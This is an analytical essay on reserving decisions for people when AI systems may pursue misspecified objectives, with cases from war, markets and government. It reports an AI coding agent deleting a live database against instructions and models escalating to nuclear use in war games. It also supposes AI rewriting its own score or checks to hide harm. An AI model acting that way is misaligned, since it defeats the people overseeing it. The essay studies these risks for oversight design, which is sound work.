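Nobody can calculate exact odds for most real decisions, but some warning signs are easy to recognise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that should affect how an organisation delegates it. They include how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, how easy the result is to verify, and how far success is a matter of preference.

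Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, reduces the list to five criteria for software security, where AI systems now write programs, defend them and attack them to find weaknesses. The first two are severity and reversibility. The third is verifiability, meaning whether something independent of the system can check the result. The fourth is how the time available compares with the time a competent person needs. The fifth is exposure to manipulation, which is high if an attacker can influence what the system sees or if the action changes the system's own training data or checks.

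Under Ghanem's rule, a system may act entirely alone only if mistakes do little harm and are quick to undo, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence. For example, it may test software for crashes on an isolated machine. If there is too little time for review, the system may act within limits set by a person, as long as the action can be undone or checked. If the harm would be severe or permanent and there is time for review, a person must approve each action, such as a change to the code that controls who can log in. If nobody can check the result independently, and the harm would be severe or attackers could interfere, the system may only give advice. Ghanem has not tested the rule, and each organisation must decide for itself what counts as severe.

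Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because reversible errors do less lasting damage. In 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database, although its instructions had forbidden changes. The company limited the damage by restoring the data from a backup.

It can be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an action. Somebody must have a complete record of the earlier state, whoever took the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Deleting an email therefore doesn't undo sending it once the recipient has read it. Restoring an old copy of a file can also erase what a colleague has added since. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools for AI agents into five classes of reversibility. When Sufi reviewed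 a sample with AI help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and most of the others were stricter.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare at present. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents using the company's models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People could review those 8,000 or so actions and leave the rest alone. However, an AI model classified each action separately, so it could have missed harm that appears only over a sequence of actions. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where saved versions make mistakes unusually easy to undo.

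### What a wrong objective adds

These criteria would be just as useful for a system that made random mistakes. But a misspecified objective biases mistakes toward whatever the proxy rewards. The choice of which decisions to reserve should therefore also depend on how much of what people care about goes unmeasured, whether the person deciding has independent information, and whether each decision affects the objectives or audits of other systems.

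A decision is more dangerous to delegate when it affects many things the AI's objective doesn't mention. Tomašev and colleagues suggest dividing a task into smaller pieces until somebody can verify each one. Suppose a hospital must choose which of two clinics to close. It can delegate forecasts of costs, patient numbers and travel times to an AI and check each one later. But all the forecasts could be right and still leave out whether elderly patients would trust the remaining clinic enough to go there. The hospital should therefore reserve the choice itself for people.

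*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should treat an AI system's answer as evidence to weigh alongside everything else they know. This helps only people who have other relevant knowledge, such as a nurse who has seen the gloves tear.

Ghanem uses planted errors, which do not come from the system, to measure how independent a reviewer is. The measure is

ρ = (share of the system's own errors missed) / (share of planted errors missed).

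If ρ is 1, the reviewer catches the system's own errors as reliably as planted ones. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of planted errors but 60% of the system's own, so that ρ is 3. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, mistakes get through in 6% of cases, not the 2% estimated from planted errors. The same reviewer might have a ρ near 1 for weak gloves and a much higher one for misleading contracts, so the hospital would need to measure ρ separately for each kind of decision.

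The table applies all these criteria to three decisions that the hospital's purchasing agent could make.

| | Buy $400 of returnable gloves | Sign a contract with a new supplier | Change how the agent is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if wrong | Small | Moderate | Affects every later order |
| Reversible | Yes | At a price | The rule is, but many orders aren't |
| Time for review | Hours | Weeks | Weeks |
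| Independent check | Strength test | Strength test and other customers | Very little, since the score defines success |
| Exposure to manipulation | Low | The supplier writes the offer | High, since the change affects the agent's own checks |
| What goes unmeasured | Little | Reliability in a shortage | Anything the new score omits |
| Sensible arrangement | The agent buys within a cap | A person approves | People decide |

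### The value of reserving a decision

A rough calculation can bring many of these criteria together. The value of reserving a decision is

p × L × q − c,

where p is the chance that the system would decide wrongly, L is the loss if it does, and q is the share of wrong decisions that a person would catch and correct. The cost of involving the person, c, includes both delay and the person's own mistakes.

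As an illustration, suppose a hospital is choosing a records system that it will use for 20 years. The AI system has a 2% chance of choosing badly, and a bad choice would cost 1,000. A person would catch half of the bad choices, and involving the person costs 4. The value of reserving the decision is 2% × 1,000 × 50% − 4 = 6, so the hospital should reserve it.

Now suppose the system forwards messages to different departments. It chooses the wrong one 5% of the time, but a mistake costs only 1. If a person would again catch half the mistakes and involving them costs 0.5, the value of involving them is 5% × 1 × 50% − 0.5 = −0.475. The system makes mistakes more often here, but involving a person costs 20 times as much as the harm it prevents.

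The result depends heavily on how many bad choices the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only 5% of bad choices of records system, the benefit falls from 10 to 1, and the value of reserving the decision falls from 6 to −3. Reserving the decision is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 20%. The testers in the Claude Code experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, would have fallen short of that.

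A negative value doesn't mean the system should make the decision, because people could also make it without the system. Suppose they chose badly 1% of the time and their work cost 6.

| Who decides | Loss from bad choices | Cost of involving people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system alone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| The system, with a reviewer who catches 50% | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| The system, with a reviewer who catches 5% | 19 | 4 | 23 |
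| People alone | 10 | 6 | 16 |

A good reviewer is the best option here, but a bad one is worse than any of the alternatives, so the hospital should keep the system out of the decision unless it can find a reviewer who does more than sign off.

Reserving too many decisions can also make a reviewer worse at catching mistakes. Suppose a hospital manager reviews ten grave decisions a day and catches half the mistakes, so that reserving them is worth 60 a day. The hospital then adds 90 routine decisions, and the overloaded manager catches only 5% of the mistakes in either group. Reserving the grave decisions is now worth −30 a day and reserving the routine ones about −45, so the gain of 60 has become a loss of about 75. An organisation should therefore judge the list of reserved decisions as a whole, as well as each decision on it.

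Another way to save people's attention is to let the agent decide when to ask for help. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a method that uses outside help as rarely as possible, while limiting how often the agent acts alone when help would have improved its output. But if the hospital defines improvement as a lower price, the agent will have no reason to ask about gloves that tear.

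### Objectives, measurements and audits

The case for reserving a decision is strongest when the decision determines what other systems pursue, what they measure or who audits them. Suppose the hospital wants to change how it scores its purchasing agent, which places 10,000 orders a year. A bad scoring rule that cost 1 per order would lose the hospital 10,000 a year. With the same 2% chance of a bad choice and a reviewer who catches half of the bad choices, review would prevent an expected loss of 100, so the hospital could spend 40 on it and still gain 60. Organisations seldom make such changes, so a week's delay does little harm.

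Decisions about what to measure affect every other limit on delegation, because people use measurements to estimate how often a system is wrong and how much harm it does. If AI systems chose the measurements, the recorded error rate could fall while the real one rose, and the estimates would then favour delegating more.

Ghanem would never let an AI system decide to change a specification, widen the limits on its own actions, retrain or replace a model, or switch off a safeguard. He would also require a person to decide what remaining risk to accept. The main reason is that an automated check can compare work with its specification but can't establish whether the specification is the right one.

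Using several different AI systems solves only part of this problem. Ghanem cites an experiment in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of the same program. Taking a majority vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But the versions often failed together, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Ghanem also cites research that found models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve. A more capable auditor might therefore share more blind spots with the system it audits.

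Keeping the choice of objective in human hands preserves the chance that a nurse, a patient or a customer who sees the harm can get somebody to change the objective. If the system could also change its own score, a complaint about torn gloves might lead it to adopt a score that counts fewer complaints. However, people chose the wrong objective in the first place, and leaving the decision with them doesn't make the next one right.

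People will still need help with technical objectives, and Ghanem would let AI systems draft changes to them. To keep a draft from shaping the decision, staff could list what they care about before they read it, and people who did not write the score could look for harm it misses.

People also need to be able to stop the system from outside, because an attacker who has corrupted a model may have corrupted every check that relies on it. A simple device that does not use the model can still trigger a shutdown, but Ghanem argues that a person has to be responsible for when it does. This argument rests partly on current legal rules, which hold people and organisations responsible for AI systems. Ghanem acknowledges that a country could change those rules.

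### Decisions that are too fast for people

Suppose malicious software is copying patient records from a hospital computer. It will finish in one minute, but a person would need ten to investigate. Requiring a person's approval before the security system acts would be useless, so the hospital has to decide in advance what the system may do.

For example, the hospital could let its security system disconnect any single computer for an hour, after which the computer reconnects unless somebody extends the block. It could forbid the system from shutting down the network that intensive care depends on. Under Ghanem's rule, if an action is outside the limits and can't wait for a person, the system can't take it at all. Sometimes the hospital will lose records that such an action would have saved, but the rule limits the harm that the security system can do. People still decide which emergency actions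 to allow, and they can take weeks to do so.

The hospital may also be able to give a person time to investigate. If it kept the records on a server that released only a few files a minute, the attacker would need hours to copy them. This would also slow ordinary work, but that could be less harmful than trusting a system with more drastic actions.

### Harm from many small decisions

The calculation can wrongly favour delegation when each decision is small but the mistakes are systematic. Suppose an AI system assigns 10,000 patients a year to wards, and having a person check each assignment would cost 0.5, or 5,000 a year. A single bad assignment does too little harm to justify checking. But the system might regularly send the patients who complain least to the most crowded ward, which could do harm of 1,000 over a year without any one assignment looking wrong.

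The hospital can instead reserve the assignment policy. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a pattern, and a yearly review costs 20 and would catch half of these patterns. The review is then worth 10% × 1,000 × 50% − 20 = 30. As with the biased hospital software, the reviewers would need to see results for whole groups of patients. Tomašev and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this danger, in which somebody divides a harmful task into pieces that all look innocent.

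Small mistakes can also cause further mistakes, for instance when an agent relies on a wrong figure that it recorded earlier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this. If an agent takes a share a of its actions without review, the average cost per action is

(1 − a)r + ah(1 + βa),

where r is the cost of a review, h is the basic harm from an unreviewed action, and β is how strongly errors spread. Suppose that r is 3 and h is 1. If errors don't spread, the organisation should review nothing. In the source's example they do spread, and the cheapest arrangement is to review about a fifth of the actions.

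Reviewing a fifth of actions costs about 2.22 per action, only slightly less than the 2.28 for reviewing none. The case for sampling is stronger if people can also find a pattern in the sample and correct it wherever it occurs.

### Losses that nobody can estimate

For the most serious decisions, people often know neither the chance of a mistake nor how large the loss would be. They can still work out how large the loss would have to be, for a given chance of a mistake, to make reserving the decision worthwhile. In the records system example, where the chance of a bad choice is 2%, that threshold is a loss of 400. The hospital may not know whether the loss would be 1,000 or 100,000, but it should reserve the decision in either case.

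Uncertainty is also a reason to avoid permanent commitments. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) applies the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's finding that keeping an option open has a value of its own when people may learn more later. For example, a hospital could permanently close its laboratory and send all its tests to an automated service. Closing it would gain 100 if the service proved reliable and lose 80 if it did not. If both outcomes are equally likely, closing the laboratory now gains 10 on average. Running both for a year would cost 5 and show whether the service was reliable. The hospital could then close the laboratory only if the service was reliable, for an average gain of 45 after the cost of the trial.

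An AI system designed to maximise expected value would wait here if it took future information into account, because waiting has the higher expected value. Li argues that such systems will tend to commit too early, but the greater danger is that the system's objective leaves out some of the loss, such as the loss of the laboratory staff's skills. The system would then rate waiting as a waste of money, and a person who knew what the staff could do would have good reason to overrule it.

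Very large losses create the opposite problem. If a mistake would cost a million, a reviewer who catches half of all mistakes and costs 4 is worthwhile even if the chance of a mistake is only eight in a million. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so anyone could justify almost any limit by imagining a big enough disaster. Whoever proposes a limit should therefore explain how the decision could lead to the disaster and what a person would notice in time to prevent it. If a person could notice nothing in time, q is zero, and a reviewer adds cost without preventing anything, however large the loss. Only a cap or a ban on the action itself would help in that case.

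## Limits on AI decisions in war, markets and government

Governments already reserve some decisions in war, markets and public administration for people. Legislators seldom wrote these rules to guard against misspecified objectives, and some of the rules are older than the AI systems they now cover. The rules vary widely, even within one domain, in how well they would contain a misspecified objective.

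### War

An army could score a targeting system on how many targets it hits, which ignores whether each target was worth hitting and who was near it. It could score a planning system on how many simulated battles it wins, which ignores anything that happens after the simulation stops, such as a defeated enemy using nuclear weapons.

War games give some idea of how language models behave when they play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested five models. Each model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, even in a scenario that began without conflict. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the safety training of the others, was the most prone to nuclear strikes.

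Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them, but adding a deadline was enough to make it aggressive, and it won 75% of the games that had one, often by escalating sharply near the end.

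Neither study trained a model to win battles, so neither measures the effect of training on a badly chosen military objective. The researchers also wrote the scenarios, and offering nuclear weapons as an option may encourage a model to use them. Still, the results are a good reason not to let such a model order an attack.

#### Nuclear launch

Governments have committed more firmly to human control over the launch of nuclear weapons than over any other military decision. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia has joined neither. These are political promises, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking them.

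The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 states, as national policy rather than as a ban, that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A stricter rule from the Biden administration forbade agencies to use AI to remove a person from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision about using nuclear weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the memorandum behind that rule, along with its associated guidance. The public text of the new memorandum contains no limit on using AI in nuclear launches, although it orders a classified annex.

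Congress may restore an explicit ban. A Senate committee's draft of the next defence act would prohibit AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July to protest the war with Iran (War on the Rocks, *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*), and Congress had still not agreed on a final version in mid-November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026).

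The strictest form of limit applies to launching intercontinental missiles, where AI may not make the decision at all. If nobody acts, no missile is launched. This restriction has little downside because the decision almost never arises and AI can't make a missile fly faster. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. A leader might have only a few minutes of that to decide, but a rival with faster software has no more time.

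The main gap is that a president relies on reports from other people and machines. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. He was right, and he could judge the warning because he had other information to compare it with. If AI systems ran the satellites and the radar and also wrote the assessment, a president would keep the formal authority to launch but have little independent reason to refuse. The Senate draft wouldn't prevent this. It would also allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

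#### Conventional weapons

Armies choose conventional targets far more often, and under much looser rules. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when they use autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. The Arms Control Association notes that this phrase has never been clearly defined. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, adds that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition either.

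The current public version of the Pentagon's directive took effect in January 2023. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the Pentagon set up a working group to help them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive binds only the Pentagon, and it prohibits no weapon outright, as the official then in charge of the policy told Breaking Defense. It therefore reserves for humans the decision to adopt a kind of weapon more clearly than the decision to fire at a particular target.

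Even this limit may loosen. The June 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. It has also revised its targeting doctrine, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, says the April 2026 text describes an expected shift from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The person would then have a veto instead of having to approve each action, so a strike would go ahead if they were distracted.

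The Pentagon replied that a person is always involved in critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, which describes the future. Although the army already has a rule about human judgement, the doctrine also makes the argument from competition, stating that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require completely autonomous systems.

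The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in October 2026 that Pentagon projects don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines for AI. It surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. But an organisation that doesn't monitor a weapon can't find out whether its objective left something out.

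Human approval can also become a formality in war. In 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine *+972* reported on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army disputed this, describing Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a rule that required only human approval would have changed nothing, because a person already approved every strike while the system largely determined who was targeted.

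The Senate draft tries to define human judgement more precisely. The Pentagon would have to ensure that people can supervise and stop a weapon, that operators receive adequate data, and that the system records what it targeted and why. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures and near misses. These records would help an auditor find patterns such as repeated strikes on the wrong kind of building, but they wouldn't give an operator more than 20 seconds to decide.

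#### What rivals have agreed

A country has less reason to loosen its limits if its rivals keep theirs. The best-known attempt to set a common rule for autonomous weapons is taking place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, its 128 parties agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument but did not agree that it would be legally binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts who draft it will recommend what legal force it should have.

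About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and a single objection can block a decision because the parties decide by consensus (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The International Committee of the Red Cross called the lack of a binding agreement a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had voted in a UN committee the month before to negotiate an instrument. States could write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

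In the same week, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

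Bessent's statements don't make clear which decisions the agreement covers. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first refers to "any military decisions" and then to major military operations. If the agreement covers only major operations, a general could approve an invasion and leave every strike in it to software. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

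The countries' September agreement was smaller but better documented. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Mint's *US, China set up AI dialogue* cites written statements from both governments. The channel does not reserve any decisions for people, but it could help a government explain that a drone attack was an accident before the other side's systems respond.

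### Markets

An investment system is usually scored on its return, which leaves out losses to other people, such as savers whose pension fund sells into a panic that the system started. A company's AI manager might maximise growth and ignore pollution that nobody charges the company for. Regulators restrict how fast a trading system can do damage, whom a lender can refuse without explanation, and who can sit on a board. They mostly let owners decide whether a person or an AI chooses their investments.

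#### How fast trading can go wrong

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that Knight had written new code for sending orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician had installed it on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function called Power Peg, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched that function on.

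When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders to buy and sell shares for customers. It didn't stop when it had bought or sold enough, because an earlier change had disconnected the part of Power Peg that kept count. Knight's software made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill only 212 customer orders. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell.

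People had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the losses worse. Knight had no procedure for quickly shutting the system off.

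The Knight Capital account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the software did not enforce it. Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or nearly $150 million a minute. At that average rate, software that enforced the limit would have stopped trading in about one second. If losses were proportional to the size of the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000. This estimate is rough because the early trades might have cost more or less than the average, but no human reviewer could have kept the loss nearly that low.

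Knight Capital's failure was caused by a software fault rather than a misspecified objective, but a cap on purchases works regardless of the cause. A system that bought too much because its score rewarded buying would have reached the same limit just as quickly.

Regulators have strengthened the rules requiring traders to build such caps since the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell and recovered within minutes. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have automatic checks that block orders above set limits before they reach an exchange. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight, which paid $12 million to settle. In the EU, firms that trade by algorithm must also have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

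Exchanges also set limits. If the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops across the country for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Separate rules pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. The pauses give people time to see what is happening. Even a very short pause can help. During the flash crash, prices began to recover just after a five-second halt in the main futures market.

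These rules bind every firm on an exchange, so a trader can't gain an advantage by ignoring them. They protect against fast harm that shows up in prices or positions, but a system that made a thousand moderate investments in companies that pollute a river would stay within every cap. If many funds used similar systems, they could also concentrate their money in the same places over several years without placing any order that looked unusual.

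#### Credit

A lender might train a system to maximise profit from loans. That objective omits the harm to people whom the system wrongly refuses. The system may never record these mistakes, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse a credit application, whether a person or software made the decision, but it doesn't require a person to make it. An applicant can correct a false record of a missed payment but can't ask a human to reconsider an accurate but misleading record.

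Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

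EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word could have made the rule easy to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at real rather than formal authority. A new consumer credit directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets applicants ask for human review whenever a lender uses automated processing to judge whether they can repay, even if a person also took part.

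But both rules depend on the applicant to act. Many people don't know that software scored them or don't have time to object, and a reviewer who sees only the complaints can't easily find a pattern in the other cases. A lender can also satisfy the rule with reviewers who rarely change a decision.

#### Owning assets and directing companies

People who worry about a gradual loss of control have proposed stricter limits on AI in markets. An AI system that could own property would no longer need anybody to delegate decisions to it. It could reinvest its profits, hire people and pay for lobbying. The US states of Idaho and Utah already bar legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and prohibit AI systems from owning property or serving as directors, officers or managers of a company.

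Company law already sets some limits of this kind. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, every director must be a natural person. Britain requires each company to have at least one director who is a natural person. The appointment of directors is a good candidate for a limit because it is rare and affects every later decision, including what the company's AI systems try to maximise.

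The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law leaves a way to avoid such rules. A person could set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that commits it to follow an algorithm's instructions, and then resign as its only member. The algorithm would then control the assets the company owns. Other legal scholars doubt that courts would accept this. State rules are also fairly easy to avoid, since American courts generally apply the law of the state in which a company is registered. Ohio's ban on AI directors might therefore have little effect on a company registered elsewhere.

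A company could more simply get round such limits by having its board approve everything an AI system proposes. In Britain, a person whose instructions a board usually follows can count as a "shadow director" and have some of a director's legal duties, but this rule doesn't cover software, which isn't a legal person. Legislators could instead make human directors show how they reached a decision, for example by recording which alternatives they considered. This would catch only the most careless boards, because an AI system could also write the record.

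### Government

A welfare agency could score an AI system on money saved, fraud found or cases closed. All three scores improve when the agency wrongly accuses someone who doesn't contest it. Two governments have caused serious harm this way, using software far simpler than current AI.

#### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government decided to recover more overpaid benefits, and it counted the expected savings in its budget. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly earnings. The scheme, which came to be called Robodebt, estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the yearly figure by 26.

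Suppose a student received $500 a fortnight in benefits for half the year and correctly reported that she had no earnings in that time. She then got a job and earned $26,000 in the other half, when she received no benefits. The software would average her earnings over the whole year, giving $1,000 a fortnight. If someone who earns that much qualifies for no benefit, it would calculate a debt of $6,500 (13 × $500), although she owed nothing.

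Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, often asking employers for pay records. The automated scheme was cheap because it removed human investigators from the process, and it eventually sent out about 20,000 letters a week. The letters asked people to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from years before. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the evidence, the software used the average and the government demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty.

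Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the plan was inconsistent with social security law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that an average did not prove a debt. They had the knowledge, time and power to reject the debts they reviewed. The department cancelled those debts but went on using averages for everyone else. It didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a ruling would have been public and harder to ignore.

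The government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

The tribunal's members could correct individual cases but could not change the rule. Ministers and senior officials controlled the rule, and the savings gave them a reason to keep it. Human review of individual cases therefore helped those who appealed, but human control of the rule did nothing for years because the ministers and officials had the same proxy objective as the software.

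Fraud cases at Michigan's unemployment agency give a rough measure of how much human review helps. Between 2013 and 2015, the agency used its MiDAS software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. It later found that 93% of the fraud findings the software made alone were wrong, compared with about 44% of those in which staff played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, but even if human involvement explains the whole gap, it still left nearly half of those findings wrong.

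#### Rules on human oversight

Article 22 of the GDPR also applies to governments, but it might not have stopped a scheme like Robodebt in Europe. A parliament can authorise automated decisions by law, and people's protection would then depend more on the safeguards in that law than on the article. Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its version. Under a 2025 act, organisations may make most significant decisions by automated means alone if they tell the people affected and offer human review. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

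Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets standards for human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those that assess eligibility for public benefits or judge whether someone can repay a loan. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Two people must confirm most identifications made by facial recognition and similar systems. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

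These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Once they apply, an agency will have to enable effective review, but it won't have to prove that its reviewers catch errors, a requirement Green proposed.

The act also has gaps in its scope. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, which might exclude a calculation as simple as Robodebt's. This second exclusion makes sense for a law about AI, but simple software with a wrong objective can do as much damage as an AI system with one.

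In the United States, agencies set many of these limits for themselves. The Department of Homeland Security prohibits its staff from relying solely on AI to make an arrest, impose a civil penalty or deny a benefit. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a revised policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses. The officer, whose job is to advance the use of AI, doesn't need a vote or a court's permission, but must document the reasons and can't waive legal requirements.

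#### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. Until then, Diella had helped citizens get documents from a government website. Rama said ministries would gradually hand over decisions on public contracts to the system, and that this would make those decisions free of corruption.

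Diella had much less legal authority than its title suggested. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. It didn't make Diella a voting member of the government, and Albania's procurement law left the award of contracts to the public bodies making the purchases. Albania had therefore not legally delegated any decisions to Diella, but officials could still do so in practice by signing whatever it recommended.

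How Diella scores bids would matter more than its title. If it ranked them by price, for instance, it could favour a builder who uses weak concrete, even without a bribe. Whoever writes the criteria also gains some of the power that procurement officials lose. In December 2025 an Albanian court placed the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest, while prosecutors investigated suspected manipulation of tenders. The case concerned the agency's own contracts, not Diella's output, but it shows why an auditor would want to examine the people who configure such a system as well as the system itself.

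### Where the limits hold best

Limits are easier to keep when the reserved decision is rare and rivals share the rule.

| Reserved decision | How often it arises | Do rivals share the rule? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons | Almost never | The US and China, but only as a promise | US policy in law, with an explicit ban in a draft bill |
| Choosing conventional targets | Constantly in a war | No | US directive under revision, UN talks due to last two years |
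| Letting a trading system exceed its caps | Seldom, though it trades constantly | Yes, within each market | Caps and halts in force |
| Refusing credit | Every day | Yes, within the US or the EU | Reasons required in the US, human review available in the EU |
| Appointing company directors | Seldom | Only within one jurisdiction | Human directors required in Delaware and Britain |
| Demanding money from benefit claimants | Every day | No direct rivals | GDPR in force, Article 14 due in December 2027 |

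Nuclear launch has both advantages, but the common rule depends on trust alone. The rule for trading is better because a regulator can inspect every firm and fine those that break it. Nobody could review each trade, so people set a few caps slowly and in advance, and software enforces them across millions of fast trades.

Welfare agencies can face pressure to automate decisions even without rivals. The Australian department could have spent another month on each case without losing anything to a competitor, but officials wanted the savings. International agreement wouldn't have helped, but a published tribunal ruling or an earlier court case might have. For such decisions, the most useful limit may be requiring an agency to suspend a rule once independent reviewers have rejected it in, say, ten cases.

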